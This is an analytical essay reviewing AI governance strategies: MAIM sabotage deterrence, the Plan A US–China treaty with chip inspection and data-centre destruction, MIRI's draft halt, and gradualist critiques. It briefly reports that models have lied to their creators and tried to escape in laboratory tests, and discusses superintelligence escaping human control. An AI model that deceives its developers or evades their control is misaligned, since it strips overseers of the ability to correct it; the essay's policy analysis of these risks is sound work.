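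Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND responded to the strategy in March 2025 with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's later restatement, their objection is that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja instead see the target as a few enormously expensive data centres that are hard to put underground and depend on fragile supply chains. The two sides seem to be counting different targets. Destroying the few sites that train the best models is a much smaller job than destroying a country's AI industry, but it leaves the country more to rebuild with.

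Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since a rival that has to protect its project spends money and time it would otherwise spend on research. Whether that delay is enough depends on the goal of the sabotage. If China wants to stop the United States from getting far ahead, a delay of a few months might be enough, because the American lead in AI 2027 is two months. If the goal is to keep anyone from building a system that humans cannot control, a delay only postpones that system, unless someone uses the time to make it safe.

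### Sending a message with an attack

Wildeford and Delaney object that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. They also say that a government can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival won't recognize an anonymous attack that looks like a software bug as a warning, and it cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker. A government that wants its warning understood has to give up some anonymity, and with it some protection from retaliation.

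A threat of sabotage might not be credible if the target could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which declared that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could refuse to accept MAIM by promising massive retaliation and by hardening and hiding its projects. The defender in the comments accepted that this was a plausible, though destabilising, way to subvert MAIM.

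Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Rehman and colleagues, is that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so the threatened state may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would target especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and leave the threatened state free to pursue others. That state would then lose less by complying, but the plan would again depend on a line between forbidden and permitted methods that is hard to see.

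A state also needs capacity to comply with a deterrent threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, treats the United States and China as unified actors, while acknowledging that private American companies make many of the key decisions. If Beijing threatened to strike unless a training run stopped, the president would quickly have to get a company to stop it. If the company went to court, Beijing might mistake the delay for defiance.

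Delaney breaks MAIM into three premises, each conditional on the ones before. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China expects to be disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM a roughly 25 percent chance of slowing AI development by six months or more. These are one researcher's judgements, but Delaney co-wrote one of the main critiques of MAIM, and 25 percent is a lot for a strategy that its critics say probably won't work.

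### Two perfectly capable governments

Even if both governments stopped delaying decisions, botching attacks and sending contradictory signals, MAIM would still need spies and saboteurs to stay ahead of the people who protect AI projects, because one government cannot discover everything if the other can hide anything. A general rise in competence could therefore undermine MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

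The proponents' remedy is for states to leave their projects vulnerable on purpose. Delaney says this could include placing data centres far from critical military and civilian sites and choosing not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the Project to keep Chinese spies out. The remedy is also in tension with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, which is to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, because a gap left open for Chinese intelligence may let in others.

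Even perfect information would not remove the motive to attack. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell showing that a coming shift in power can lead to conflict even when both sides know everything about each other. The rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its advantage, but the penalties for breaking its word may look trivial once it has that advantage, and new leaders may want different things. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one or use it against them, so some uncertainty might help keep the peace.

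The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how this differs from a nuclear standoff. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of acting either way. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when the prize is worth

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is negligible, the gamble is worthwhile for a prize of about 11 when the chance of success is 90 percent, but the prize must be 9,900 when the chance is 1 percent. Secure retaliatory forces keep the chance of success, π, low, so waiting is safe. In the model's AI race, the state that comes second has no such forces. The winner either dominates it completely or loses control of the AI and ruins both states. Sabotage can replace these forces as a deterrent only if it comes before the rival finishes, so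 states have an incentive to strike early.

Mazarr makes the same point without the algebra, arguing that Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. The earlier RAND commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics wrongly judge MAIM as a system of retaliation, and that the temptation to strike comes from superintelligence itself. They are right about the source of the temptation, and agreed escalation ladders and inspections could reduce false alarms. But even perfectly capable governments would face a deadline for attacking, and publishing the threat wouldn't remove that deadline.

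The deadline does depend on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would let one country dominate. The defender in the comments agreed that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap between them stayed reliably small. Mazarr proposes that both governments invest in resilience and pledge not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

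MIRI would keep the threats but draw the red lines much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, but governments would be watching factories and counting chips, which is much easier than judging from abroad how much an AI system is contributing to its own development.

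## Treaty plans that rely on inspection and enforcement

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their data centres, which makes it easier to count each country's chips. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026): buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely and keep its progress reversible. To follow them, two governments that distrust each other would have to do a long series of jobs well.

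### Plan A step by step

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the next president proposes a joint regulatory regime, which China accepts. Both countries declare their compute, and the world stops training new models while negotiators settle the details.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they do.

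Governments also have to find the chips already sold. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed sites, where each country can install monitoring equipment and audit what the other is doing.

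In the early 2030s companies continue training, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, development continues to superintelligence.

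Kokotajlo expects the two governments to keep working together after they sign a treaty. He compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Each country would still regulate its own companies, so Plan A requires both to maintain competent regulators and a working relationship for a decade.

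Alexander gives several reasons for not taking much longer than ten years. Arms control agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, it could use them to produce an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than ten years. And as chips and algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. But even ten years may be too long. Friedman reports a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment, so the agreement has only about an even chance of lasting as long as it needs to.

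### What the authors stipulate and what they argue for

Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat. This assumption has to cover much more than the president's opinions, because Congress would have to pass the laws and the courts would have to let the government move privately owned chips. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, but the blogger hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary* that the authors don't pursue the point because they assume the United States acts well.

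The AI Futures Project argues that China's leaders would consent because they have their own reasons to fear fast AI progress and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The blogger 1a3orn doubts this in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, putting the American lead at perhaps eight months and pointing out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. 1a3orn argues that a confident, rising power might not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. The AI Futures Project replied in the comments that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

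Friedman objects to the terms, which would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. These are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. China's consent therefore depends on the stipulation about America, because the Chinese government in the scenario accepts an offer that only an unusually generous American president would make.

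The decisions that the two governments make together are harder to interpret. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and finally agree on a ban. 1a3orn objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, and that it leaves unclear whether wise decisions are a prediction or merely a hope. The AI Futures Project answered that it had debated how much structure to add, that it would welcome a better design, and that even improvised bargaining would improve on the status quo. It may be right about the status quo, but a government about to make its economy vulnerable to its main rival would probably want to know how the two would settle disputes.

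### Whether inspectors could find and watch the chips

Chips are a sensible thing to inspect. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the most advanced AI requires huge amounts of compute, and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Because few factories make AI chips, inspectors could also use factory output to estimate how many chips exist and therefore how many are missing.

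The 98.5 percent figure still depends on how well investigators do their work. They can use sales records to find a chip only if the records name its real owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. The authors expect a covert Chinese project to fail, but hardlyworking1 says they assume that governments carry out the verification steps competently.

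Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to know what the chips are doing. An early goal is to let a company run its existing models (inference) while preventing it from training new ones. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas a model answering questions sends out mostly text. Inspectors could therefore remove the fastest connections between racks of chips and limit the speed of the rest.

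Suppose a model has a trillion weights, an update takes one byte per weight, and each rack is limited to sending 10 megabytes a second. One full update is then a terabyte and takes about 28 hours to send, which would make ordinary training impractically slow. The racks could still send text easily. Developers are working on training methods that exchange much less data, so the limit would not be a complete solution.

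Inspectors could also record the traffic entering and leaving the racks, then rerun a small random sample of the computations on a separate machine. If the results matched, the chips had probably been running an approved model. Even a small sample would probably catch a company that cheated often.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could, in principle, use off-the-shelf parts fitted to existing chips. Confidential data would never leave the building. But the design depends on guards and inspectors to make sure the devices are wired correctly, and it was still only a plan. The engineering firm Amodo was further along, and its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system that repeats computations for a single rack of Nvidia chips.

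Alexander thinks that the technology would take one to two years to prepare. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, accurate reporting, large-scale monitoring and protection against hidden signals had either not started or was not on track. The two accounts are compatible, because Alexander's one to two years would begin only when the work does. Friedman adds that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement, covering about 99 percent of AI compute, in roughly three years.

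The equipment would be fairly cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the Kokotajlo interview, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and equipping each new data centre would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to its cost. Finding trained people may be harder than finding the money. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, estimates that fitting and checking the equipment would take an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors (Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*). They would have to be trained before the president approached Beijing to avoid a long delay at the start of the agreement.

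Data centres are also easier to inspect than mobile AI devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for such devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Taking apart a country's drones would reveal more about its defences than visiting a server hall.

Monitoring would not remove the need for trust either, though the authors call the deal "trustless". Friedman lists what each government would still have to trust, including the other side's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Inspectors can also spy. If they caught a violation, the other government would still have to respond.

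### Destroying the data centres if the deal fails

The planned response to serious violations is mutually assured compute destruction, which follows from Kokotajlo's principle of keeping progress reversible. Under Plan A, governments hold back algorithmic progress but let companies keep building data centres, because larger models of a familiar kind may be easier to understand and control than smaller, cleverer ones. If the agreement then broke down, the race would resume with far more compute.

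In the scenario, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each would have difficulty defending them. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to prevent the United States from taking them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

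Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, considers what would happen if the arrangement broke down. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day after a breakdown in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

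Governments would have to detect a violation and destroy the chips in less time than that. If they needed several days, the violator could copy its weights and algorithms to a safe place, or send troops to defend the sites. A delay like the White House's in AI 2027 would be far too long.

Davidson worries most about whether leaders would actually destroy a cheating country's data centres. Plan A depends on their willingness to do so, but they would lose their own data centres in return, and fear of that retaliation would deter them, as it deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

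In 2040 the United States would have about 35 percent of the world's compute and China about 20 percent. Each would also keep some chips in storage that its rival couldn't reach, and the United States would have about ten times as many of those. If both sides destroyed everything else, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. So a Chinese leader who responded to American cheating in this way would lose China's data centres and fall further behind. Both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

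To get around slow and reluctant governments, Davidson considers having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, but this would make a false alarm catastrophic. False alarms are a real concern because, as 1a3orn points out, experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project has begun, whereas radar can show that a missile is on its way. Friedman adds that a government whose data centres a rival can easily destroy may be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

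Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall but leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. Each country would then have less to destroy if the agreement failed. But better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, so secret projects would benefit more.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, eight months before Plan A appeared, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that governments halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

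The treaty would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP. Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

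| Task | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Make joint decisions | Leaders and regulators bargain case by case | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| Control chips | License sales, find existing chips, move them to inspected sites | Much the same |
| Limit training | Raise a shared ceiling, then pause at expert level | Ban runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Control research | Companies publish their methods, and regulators ban the most dangerous | Ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
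| Bring in other countries | Offer compute, access to models and wealth | Offer security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions if needed |
| Respond to violations | Destroy data centres | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project |

Both plans need a nearly complete count of the world's chips. MIRI's researchers propose that intelligence agencies and police find them using supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Under Plan A, regulators in both countries would also have to judge repeatedly whether a more capable class of models was safe. Regulators under MIRI's plan would mostly enforce a numerical limit, which takes less expertise and leaves less to argue about.

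But a fixed compute limit constrains developers less each year, because better algorithms let them do more with the same compute. The draft therefore also bans some research, which is much harder to police than data centres because a few people with a whiteboard may be enough to develop a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, who need courage in any country and much more in China. Plan A would make companies publish their research, which would show both regulators and anyone running a secret project what is being tried.

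MIRI's halt would also have to cover more countries and last longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and propose building up to the agreement in stages.

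The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a full halt but thinks even a well-implemented one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It puts the risk for Plan A at 48 percent. If a halt faced that same risk in each decade, its chance of surviving thirty years in good condition would be about 14 percent (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52). MIRI's researchers would answer that reaching superintelligence before anyone can control it is worse than a treaty that might fail. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan A as written would probably fail, but that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

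### Borrowed strengths and chip factories

Friedman's central complaint is that Plan A assumes the United States can command industry as China does and that China will be as open to auditors as the United States is. The objection fits the hardest tasks well. The American government would have to relocate and refit equipment belonging to some of the world's richest companies, within a few years and despite legal opposition from those companies. The Chinese government would have to truthfully declare sites linked to its armed forces and let foreigners check them.

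Under the plan, independent evaluators would do much of the technical analysis, so regulators would need fewer experts. Friedman accepts that this might help with knowledge but says it wouldn't provide legal authority, competent procurement or enforcement. If an evaluator reports that a company is breaking the rules, only a government can make the company stop.

Alexander replies that much of the work is ordinary regulation. Under Plan A, as he describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. American law treats the makers and sellers of Xanax, an addictive prescription drug, in much the same way. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer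 of them and larger companies own them. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is.

He also points out that the Trump administration imposed several similar rules in January 2026, with little public notice. Chipmakers had to verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of the places where the chips would go, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. So even an American government that favours light regulation of AI has been willing to write such rules.

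This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that governments can't regulate chip production at all, but a weaker answer to Friedman. Drug inspectors work for the country whose factories they inspect, and drug regulation doesn't require American companies to admit Chinese auditors or install switches that Beijing controls. The comparison also doesn't show that China would be honest about its military sites. Alexander has shown that the early chip controls need only capacities that governments already have, while Friedman's doubts apply mainly to reciprocal inspection and enforcement.

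### Selective optimism and partial success

Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts of Plan A, calls his objection to it "Selective Optimism". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi summarises the objection as saying that the scenario is an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily tell what they should aim for from what the authors included for realism. If American agencies do their jobs smoothly in the story, a reader judging state capacity can't tell whether the authors expect that, recommend it or needed it for the plot.

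*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a Google DeepMind policy specialist who prefers muddling through, partly accepts this. It concedes that description should have been better separated from recommendation, and a supplement on the plan's assumptions was published to help. It also defends detailed planning with the example of the Normandy landings, whose planners knew events would depart from the plan but could not have coordinated the invasion without one. But the Allies already had an army, whereas much of what Plan A needs doesn't yet exist.

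Kokotajlo has a simpler defence, which Zvi quotes: "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. He and his co-authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. But for someone who thinks the present course is much more dangerous than that, a 5 percent chance of a better one could be worth considerable effort.

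Low odds would matter even less if governments could get some of the plan's benefit by carrying out only part of it, or by doing it badly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says they could. He thinks that verification and strong transparency are the core of the plan and would help a lot by themselves, and that a poor version could lead to a better one. This is plausible for verification and transparency, because a registry that covers 90 percent of chips is more useful than no registry, and if companies published their research, outsiders could see dangerous practices sooner even without a treaty.

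Carrying out only some parts of Plan A could do harm. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but skip the requirement to publish algorithms. That would concentrate power, which Plan A is meant to prevent. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, argues in the assumptions supplement that building the data centres is a good idea only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both verification and mutually assured compute destruction are reliable. If governments allowed the data centres to be built but botched the arrangements for destroying them, a breakdown of the agreement would leave the world in a faster race than if they had never signed.

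The order in which governments act therefore matters a great deal. They could count chips, test monitoring equipment and train inspectors long before anyone builds a data centre in Mongolia, and would lose little if the rest of the plan never happened. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American officials would learn whether they could inspect their own data centres before promising to inspect China's.

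## Views that expect governments to fall short

Plan A, MAIM and Aschenbrenner's Project all depend on governments doing unfamiliar things well once they are frightened enough. Some critics doubt that they would, but draw very different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather let many institutions learn by trial and error.

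### Why danger may not wake anyone

Google's chief executive has argued that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is "actually pretty high", but that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this hope in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that people in the AI industry often expect regulation to solve the problem, while policymakers in Washington often assume that the companies have their AI under control. Both groups can be worried and still do nothing, because each is waiting for the other to act.

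Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a warning shot would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system and might suggest the wrong remedy. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. People also get used to smaller warning signs easily. Around 2010, some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, with little reaction.

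Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical evidence is Covid. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or better at spreading. Researchers still disagree about whether Covid came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a remote chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and society would lose little. But in August 2025 the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world. If governments couldn't ban those experiments, they seem unlikely to stop AI research that companies expect to make them rich.

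This argument has since weakened. In July 2026 the US government issued what the National Institutes of Health called its first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The ban covers only federally supported research, though a working group will consider privately funded work (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

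Years earlier, Soares had argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that governments would also waste an AI warning shot. A commenter asked whether he would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. The US government took more than six years from the start of the pandemic to do so, and its policy binds only the United States. A response this slow and limited would still be useful if AI took decades to become dangerous, but not in an intelligence explosion.

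An opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, took the ban on gain-of-function research as a sign that President Trump could also step in on AI. But a government can stop such research fairly easily when it is paying for it, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own money.

Covid is also only one case. Another commenter on Soares's post thought there might be a 10 percent chance of sensible government action on AI despite the pandemic, because governments are large and inconsistent. The commenter suggested the ban on biological weapons as a possible success. This fits Skocpol's point about unevenness, and it makes a government's failure in the pandemic fairly weak evidence about how it would handle AI chips.

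### Whether stopping is easier than steering

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want these governments to agree on an international halt and enforce it for decades. They argue that this would be easier than managing AI development carefully.

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single international institute that continues AI research while everyone else stops. Its officials might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades, while eager scientists promised a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the institute would attract bureaucrats who think approving research is part of the job. They compare the pressure to Chernobyl, where operators had attempted the same safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt destroyed the reactor. Calling it off again would have been embarrassing. NASA likewise launched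 the space shuttle *Challenger* on its final flight after three delays in quick succession.

The pressure they describe is real, but both examples are disasters, and there are no public inquiries into cases where managers sensibly delayed a launch repeatedly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say they are less confident about institutions than about machine intelligence.

The case that governments could halt AI development is stronger for hardware. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the 200-ton machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that another country would probably need over a decade to copy the whole supply chain. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways governments could use this advantage, such as watching for new chip factories, restricting their equipment and inspecting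 or shutting down existing ones. Data centres are hard to hide even inside a mountain, because without a power line, 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker lorry of diesel every day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

Governments have also often obstructed technology. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear power, which regulators have severely held back. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because a halt on superintelligence fails if one determined country ignores it, while a country that stops building reactors gets most of what it wanted even if its neighbours continue.

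Research would be much harder to stop than chip production. Yudkowsky and Soares think perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people have the skills to improve the leading algorithms, but they admit that a conservative estimate could be far higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. They would make some research illegal and encourage a taboo against it, like the voluntary ban on certain DNA experiments that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference. They also suggest paying researchers to work on something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists. Most people would probably obey a law against the research, but to find those who didn't, a government would have to know what its programmers do in private, and few democracies have or should have that knowledge.

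Their comparison between halting and managing is also uneven. They credit the leaders who carry out the halt with understanding that they and their families will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but apparently not the officials who run the research institute. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether leaders will come to believe in the danger. But leaders who believed in it would presumably appoint cautious people to run an institute, and leaders who didn't would let a ban lapse.

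If leaders are equally frightened under both plans, the halt still takes less technical judgement, but it requires enforcement in more countries and for longer. Yudkowsky opens *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that taxation ultimately depends on a gun.

So it isn't clear that a halt needs less state capacity overall. The stronger reason for a halt is technical. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so even a very well-run institute would fail, just as a well-organised team of alchemists would fail to make gold. Someone who thinks the problem is merely difficult can reasonably prefer a managed slowdown.

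MIRI accepts that governments are not ready to halt AI development. According to openparliament.ca, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian parliamentarians that the world cannot yet verify and enforce an agreement to do so. He wants governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the capacity to stop, before they decide whether to use it. This fits poorly with another participant's advice, in the discussion of Soares's post, to favour plans that still work if governments behave foolishly, because a halt would fail if governments were even moderately foolish.

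### Muddling through

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a better model is invented, firms still have to build products with it, and hospitals or banks have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before they can rely on those products. Governments would therefore have time to see what goes wrong and correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer investing in resilience to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they oppose because they think it would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile.

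If organisations adopt AI slowly, each government has less to deal with at any one time. But some dangerous uses don't depend on organisations changing. A criminal with a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview would not need any institution's approval to use it. Slow adoption therefore gives regulators more time to deal with AI in medicine than with AI-assisted hacking.

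Krier's objections to Plan A have much in common with this view. The AI Futures Project quotes all nine of them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier writes that government strategies normally leave room to change course, whereas Plan A is a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He thinks such a guide might suit a narrow question, but for something as broad as AI and the economy it starts to look like central planning. Under the plan, he argues, a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit, limit the world's computers and robots, and create artificial scarcity. Krier would keep precautionary rules for a few dangers such as biological weapons and otherwise rely on trial and error.

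He thinks this approach has already worked better than pessimists expected. Companies, academics and charities are developing outside audits, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and tests for dangerous capabilities. He adds that if developers had stopped at GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, people would now know much less about how AI behaves.

The AI Futures Project answers that Plan A has no central planner. The plan would put more companies at the frontier and give more countries a say, while regulators would ban only the most dangerous research and publish their evidence. Developers would pause at roughly the highest level of capability they could still control, which is well beyond GPT-2. Krier worries about the state becoming too powerful, and the group replies that the American president can already take over a company's work with the Defense Production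 Act or block its models with export controls. One commenter objected that using those powers takes a lot of political capital and that the government might lose in court. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this objection, since the threat to use the act came to nothing and one of two courts ruled against the government.

Krier also finds the plan politically naive. He asks what would happen to Taiwan, and why the rest of the world would quietly accept two powers building data centres in Canada and Mongolia. Above all, he asks how the Chinese public could "see what regulators are doing and why", as the group promises. The AI Futures Project repeats that China would agree because it is losing the race and will come to realise it. The group concedes that it dislikes its own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier also criticises. It does not address Taiwan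 or public scrutiny in China in its reply. The second omission is more serious, because the group answers the charge of central planning by saying that outsiders can check the regulators' work.

### Where the two sides talk past each other

Much of this disagreement is over what "central planning" means. The AI Futures Project uses the term for a single authority in charge of AI, which Plan A doesn't have. Krier means a small number of officials setting limits for everybody else, and Plan A would involve that. One of the plan's defenders at the AI Futures Project acknowledged in the comments that it would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects them to do badly. The same commenter added that the plan uses markets where it can, for example by letting companies trade permits under a cap.

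Krier and the AI Futures Project also mean different things by trial and error. Krier means many institutions trying different rules and dropping those that fail. The AI Futures Project means having ten years to experiment with AI systems and regulations, rather than the few months a race might allow. A commenter pointed out that both could be right about transparency. Making companies publish their research might give policymakers more room to learn, but it would also be an enormous change to make all at once.

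The two sides also compare Plan A with different alternatives. The AI Futures Project says that Krier is in practice advocating "Plan D", the uncontrolled race that ends in disaster in AI 2027. Krier expects no such race to superintelligence and doubts, for instance, that the economy will grow by 50 percent in 2032. The project's commenter thought the central disagreement was whether superintelligence is real, but Krier had already called this a misunderstanding. He questions whether very capable AI must arrive in a sudden leap or as a single entity with its own drives.

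The AI Futures Project doesn't predict either of those things. It expects many AIs with different goals, and a smooth intelligence explosion over months or years. But a smooth change can still be too quick for a legislature. A regulator that needed two years to notice that a rule was failing and replace it could do so five times in Plan A's extra decade, but not even once in an explosion that lasted a year. Krier's approach works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to learn, while Plan A requires governments that are already capable enough to slow it down.

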